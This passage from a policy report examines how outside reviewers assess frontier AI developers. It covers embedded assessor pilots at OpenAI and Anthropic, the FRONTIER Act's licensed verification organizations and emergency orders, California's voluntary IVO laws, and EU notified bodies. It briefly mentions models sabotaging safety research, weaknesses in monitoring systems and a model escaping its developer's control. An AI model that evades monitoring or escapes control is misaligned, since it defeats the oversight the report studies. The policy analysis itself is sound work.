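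| What the assessor can reveal about the limits | Whether it thinks a removal was justified | How removals affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether removals affected its conclusions |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the full report, including results on internal models that Transluce may not publish. Outsiders have the least chance to examine these models.

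Conversations with staff are restricted too. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives worried employees good reason to keep quiet.

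In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

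OpenAI can also request a delay before publication. If OpenAI makes four important changes a year, each extra month cuts the chance that a finding is still up to date by more than a quarter. A delay makes sense if OpenAI needs time to fix a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the assessor should set a deadline for it.

Apollo's and Transluce's pilots will end without anyone having to cancel them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes to be invited back for broader work has some reason to soften the criticism in its first report.

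### Knowledge and familiarity

Access to private information has already changed outside reviewers' conclusions. Anthropic concluded in an August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour was low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. The private version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring systems responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested, and that two routes to sabotage of safety research were more likely.

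Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR also considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

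None of this looks like capture, but METR's team had only just moved in, and Jurkovic and colleagues had written their review without the new access. Gyges points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for evaluators are less strict than those for accountants who audit companies. Evaluators must own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it for money or operations, but they can be friends or former housemates of its employees.

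Resident assessors might also adopt the company's way of thinking without becoming friends with anyone there. They learn about each system from the people who built it, and after a month of hearing about deadlines, they find the reasons for a shortcut more convincing. Cotra observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, so much depends on judgement. A bank examiner who has become too friendly still has to explain a missing capital reserve, but an AI assessor can more easily come to sincerely share the company's opinion that a risk is small. Readers can't check that opinion if the company has removed the evidence.

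The accreditor should therefore keep the residents but give the decision to other people. Residents could report important changes as they happen, preserve evidence and start a review when one is needed. Once a year, reviewers who had never worked at the company would examine the same evidence and reach their own conclusions. If they repeatedly found serious problems that the residents had seen and considered minor, that would suggest the company had captured the residents. Gujarat's regulator could catch dishonest auditors in a similar way, by repeating their measurements.

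Rotation would help too, but residents need months to understand a developer's systems, so replacing a whole team at once would lose most of what it had learned. With a team of six, the accreditor could replace one person every four months. Each would then stay for two years, and at least five of the six would always understand the developer's systems.

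## Laws and bills that license private reviewers

METR's team works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A law could make such reviews compulsory, and several lawmakers have turned to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their systems. The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Congress has not passed it. California has a law on IVOs, but it does not require developers to use them.

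### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents |
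| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and practices are adequate |

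A company falls into a tier only if it meets all of that tier's conditions, so the bill combines the weaknesses of compute, revenue and spending as triggers. A developer that trains efficiently enough to stay below 10²⁶ operations escapes all three tiers, however much it spends. A rich start-up with no product to sell stays in the lowest tier. The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out. The power to lower the compute threshold would be more useful, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

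The 36-month window partly deals with companies that cut their AI spending. If a developer spent $4 billion a year on AI for three years and then stopped, its 36-month total would fall from $12 billion by about $333 million a month. The total would drop below $10 billion after six months, which would end the IVO's assessments, but it would stay above $1 billion for 33 months. For more than two years after those assessments ended, if the company's revenue held up, an auditor would still check whether it followed its own rules for guarding its old models, but nobody would have to check whether those rules were good enough.

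### Two kinds of review

A large developer's framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, which goes further than California's SB 53. Each year, the developer would hire a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor would need technical expertise but no licence. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and describe any important deviations. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

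The IVO's assessment covers a very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the developer uses only internally. The IVO must judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

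Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes, but at 1% the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Ten developers would need about three decades without a catastrophe to rule out even the 1% figure, so the verdict would depend on a probability that the IVO cannot measure. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a very profitable model might pass with weaker safeguards than one that earned little.

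The IVOs would set much of the practical standard. To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests, metrics and methods, its procedure for correcting weaknesses, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. This is close to Hadfield's regulatory markets, in which private regulators develop their own methods under government supervision. Two licensed IVOs could assess the same developer differently, but both would have to meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would write.

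The IVO's right of access is much stronger than anything METR has negotiated. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to systems and staff on request. The developer may impose reasonable security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO's report must describe any important limit on what the IVO could see. If the developer removes too much from the public version, a federal or participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

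Payment is the weakest part of the bill. The developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, though the bill doesn't specify who pays. The bill bans fees that depend on the result for the compliance auditor, but the section on IVOs has no equivalent ban. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing funding, which could fill the gap. But unless those rules also restrict switching, a developer could still leave a strict IVO for a lenient one.

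### Deadlines after a bad report

An IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. It sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the final version before the government sees it. If the report arrives on 1 March and recommends corrections, the developer has until 15 March to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give its opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

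The bill also requires an IVO to issue a supplementary report within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has gained an unexpected ability. The developer and the IVO then have a week each to respond, and the Under Secretary must receive the results within 21 days of the developer getting the report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

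None of these deadlines is for finishing the repairs. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that refuse access, miss a deadline or mislead the Under Secretary, but it sets no penalty for leaving a weakness in place. A developer could meet its deadline by promising a token repair, even if the IVO then called the repair inadequate. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the strictness of the system would depend heavily on those rules.

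If an IVO finds that a developer's defences would not stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing its best model, but no attack seems likely soon, it can publish its criticism and recommend better defences. The bill's stronger powers are for emergencies. A college accreditor in a similar position could issue a warning or put the college on probation.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order may be narrow, such as one that stops the developer from giving the model to new customers or allows its use only with a particular safeguard.

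The Secretary starts with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the restrictions lapse. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding based on current facts.

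The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by training the model a little more. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

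The word "imminent" may cause disputes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A broad reading would cover a poorly guarded model today, even if nobody is about to steal it, while a narrow reading would make the Secretary wait until an attack was close. The Secretary is also a member of the president's cabinet, and would face the pressures that make any government reluctant to penalize a company it needs.

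These orders would become the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised or politically motivated bans on that ground, but if the Secretary refused to issue an order, nobody else in the federal government could restrict the model for that reason.

### An IVO's licence and its immunity

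The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan is misleading, if it departs from the plan in important respects, if its methods become obsolete, if it loses its independence or if it neglects its legal duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had not made them.

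This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing. If its staff notice a flaw in a client's security and leave it out to keep the client happy, they put the IVO's whole business at risk. The exception could also encourage defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness in case one turns out to matter, which would protect the IVO more than it would help the developer.

The bill's immunity clause weakens the pressure on IVOs. If an IVO held a licence when it assessed the model, victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury that it caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. So a company whose data centre burned down could not sue the IVO. The immunity would apply even if the IVO later lost its licence because of that assessment. The bill gives the developer no such protection.

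Suppose a careless assessment saves an IVO $1 million in staff time, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Suppose also that the carelessness raises the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that only a catastrophe would expose it:

expected cost of losing the licence = 0.005 × $50 million = $250,000

An independent verification organization (IVO) would gain financially by being careless. If victims could sue and the IVO carried $1 billion of insurance, the expected damages would be up to 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, and the insurer would want to know how carefully the IVO worked. Liability without insurance would add much less, because an IVO cannot pay out more than it owns.

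There is still a good case for immunity. A non-profit with a few dozen staff could not survive a lawsuit over a disaster, and insurers are already trying to limit their cover for AI. Without immunity, the most careful evaluators might refuse the work and leave it to those with little to lose. Fear of lawsuits might also lead IVOs, on their lawyers' advice, to write vaguer reports.

Regular checks could replace some of the lost pressure to be careful. The Under Secretary can order a second assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first. If the government had another IVO repeat one assessment in five, and this exposed half of the careless ones, the expected cost of carelessness would be 0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $5 million. The insured IVO would face the same expected cost in court, but only after a disaster. Gujarat used repeat measurements of factory pollution in a similar way. But the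 bill permits these checks without requiring them, and the Under Secretary would have to be willing to revoke a licence when an IVO failed one. With only two or three IVOs, revoking a licence would leave developers short of reviewers, much as withdrawing recognition from ACICS left its colleges looking for a new accreditor.

### Support, objections and progress in Congress

OpenAI supports the bill, as do some groups that had already promoted outside review, including Fathom, a non-profit that advocates IVOs. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, had worried about an earlier draft but called the July version the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", an assessment that Rep. Lori Trahan's office publicized.

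The bill's most controversial provision would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lawyers could argue over whether the word "new" spares laws already in force, such as SB 53. Developers would gain a single set of federal rules, which would be stricter than California's in several respects. For example, losing control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody got hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. But states would lose the power to try stronger rules if the federal system proved weak.

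In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to these limits on the states and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee who knew that managers had misled the IVO would often have no incident to report. The bill also contains no protection against retaliation. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff may want that protection before they speak frankly to a reviewer.

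The LessWrong post's more practical objection is that the bill would create an "unprepared, underpowered office" to run the system. The office would have to write rules for frameworks and IVOs within 180 days, judge each applicant's methods and read a steady flow of reports. The government's existing AI testing centre, CAISI, is poorly equipped to help. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

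Even a capable office would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due at the end of June. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO three months later, the very large developers would have until September 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. At the current pace of AI development, the models in that report would be very different from those that worried Congress in 2026.

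The bill has made little visible progress. On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had hoped for a committee session that month and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

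### California's voluntary system

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside review on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, had passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating IVOs. Under the official digest of the enacted law, an IVO must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and choosing methods to assess them. The agency must hold working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must submit an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

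AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, explains that the two sponsors had amended their bills to work together.

Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO. McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework", but some reports make it sound stronger. CIO Dive wrote that the law sets out how IVOs can assess AI systems "for compliance with state law", which could suggest that they will police SB 53. GovBuddy, a bill-tracking website, still describes a standards commission that legislators removed before the final vote.

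The earliest version of SB 813 was much closer to accreditation. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies for three-year terms to certify AI models and applications and to withdraw certification from those that fell short. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and keep it, although the certificate would have covered the model rather than the company.

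The digest of the final law contains neither the certificate nor the presumption. A developer could still offer a good assessment as evidence that it had been careful, but a court could reject it. This avoids the risk of a lenient reviewer shielding a careless company from liability to its victims, but it also leaves developers with little to gain from a strict review unless customers or insurers start to ask for one.

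The software industry group BSA worried that even this mild system would pull California away from international standards. BSA acknowledges that the law directs the agency to consider those standards and, "to the extent practicable", to align its procedures with existing ones. A company that sells worldwide has good reason to want one audit instead of several. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how much risk to accept, so California would have to go beyond it for IVOs to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

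### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

Illinois's SB 315 centres on annual audits, which suit slow-changing matters such as security management better than new models. The audits would still let outsiders examine a company regularly. The FRONTIER Act would also displace state requirements like this one for catastrophic-risk audits, but California's IVO law might survive because it places no requirements on developers.

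Connecticut has chosen to run a pilot with up to five IVOs, which could produce evidence that no legislature has had so far. For example, if the state persuaded two IVOs to assess the same system separately, it could find out whether they agreed more often than hospital inspectors did. But the leading frontier developers are based elsewhere, so the pilot may attract mostly smaller companies with simpler products. Virginia has gone no further than studying the idea.

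### Notified bodies in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act already uses private reviewers for particular AI systems. These reviewers, called notified bodies, are certifiers approved by a national authority, as TÜV Rheinland was for breast implants. Most makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, may check their own compliance. But a notified body must review some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. It examines the maker's quality management and the system's technical documents, then issues a certificate that lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system. The maker normally chooses and pays the notified body. Unlike an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the notified body must usually carry liability insurance. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose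 models instead, so no notified body has to review OpenAI or Anthropic as a company.

### Whether any of these measures accredits the developer

None of these laws and bills sets up institutional accreditation for developers. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because a licensed outside reviewer (an IVO) would regularly judge whether a very large developer's practices as a whole were adequate. But the bill would not create a status that the IVO could grant to the developer, make conditional or withdraw. It mentions accreditation only in a list of approvals that states could not require developers to get as a way of reducing catastrophic risk.

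The American measures license, designate or register reviewers, much as the Department of Education recognizes college accreditors, but they have no equivalent of an accredited college. The table compares the most developed measures. Illinois's annual audits are closest to the first column, while Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study are too preliminary to include.

| Part of the system | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU: notified bodies |
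|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | The developer's own framework, above a federal minimum | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, judged by the IVO's approved methods | The state agency will identify them with working groups | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| Access | Full, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | Full, with any important limits described in the report | Whatever the developer agrees to | Technical documents, with data and tests where needed |
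| Reviewer | A qualified third party without a licence | A licensed IVO of the developer's choice | A designated IVO or registered auditor, if the developer wants one | An approved certifier, usually of the maker's choice |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Left to federal rules | Presumably the developer | Usually the maker |
| Penalty | Fines for breaking the framework or skipping the audit | Fines for obstruction, and emergency orders for imminent danger | None for declining a review | No certificate, so no legal sale where one is compulsory |
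| Oversight of the reviewer | Little beyond rules on competence and conflicts of interest | Licence, repeat assessments and revocation | Designation and a state registry | A national authority that can withdraw approval |
| Status the developer can lose | None | None | None | A certificate for the system, not the company |
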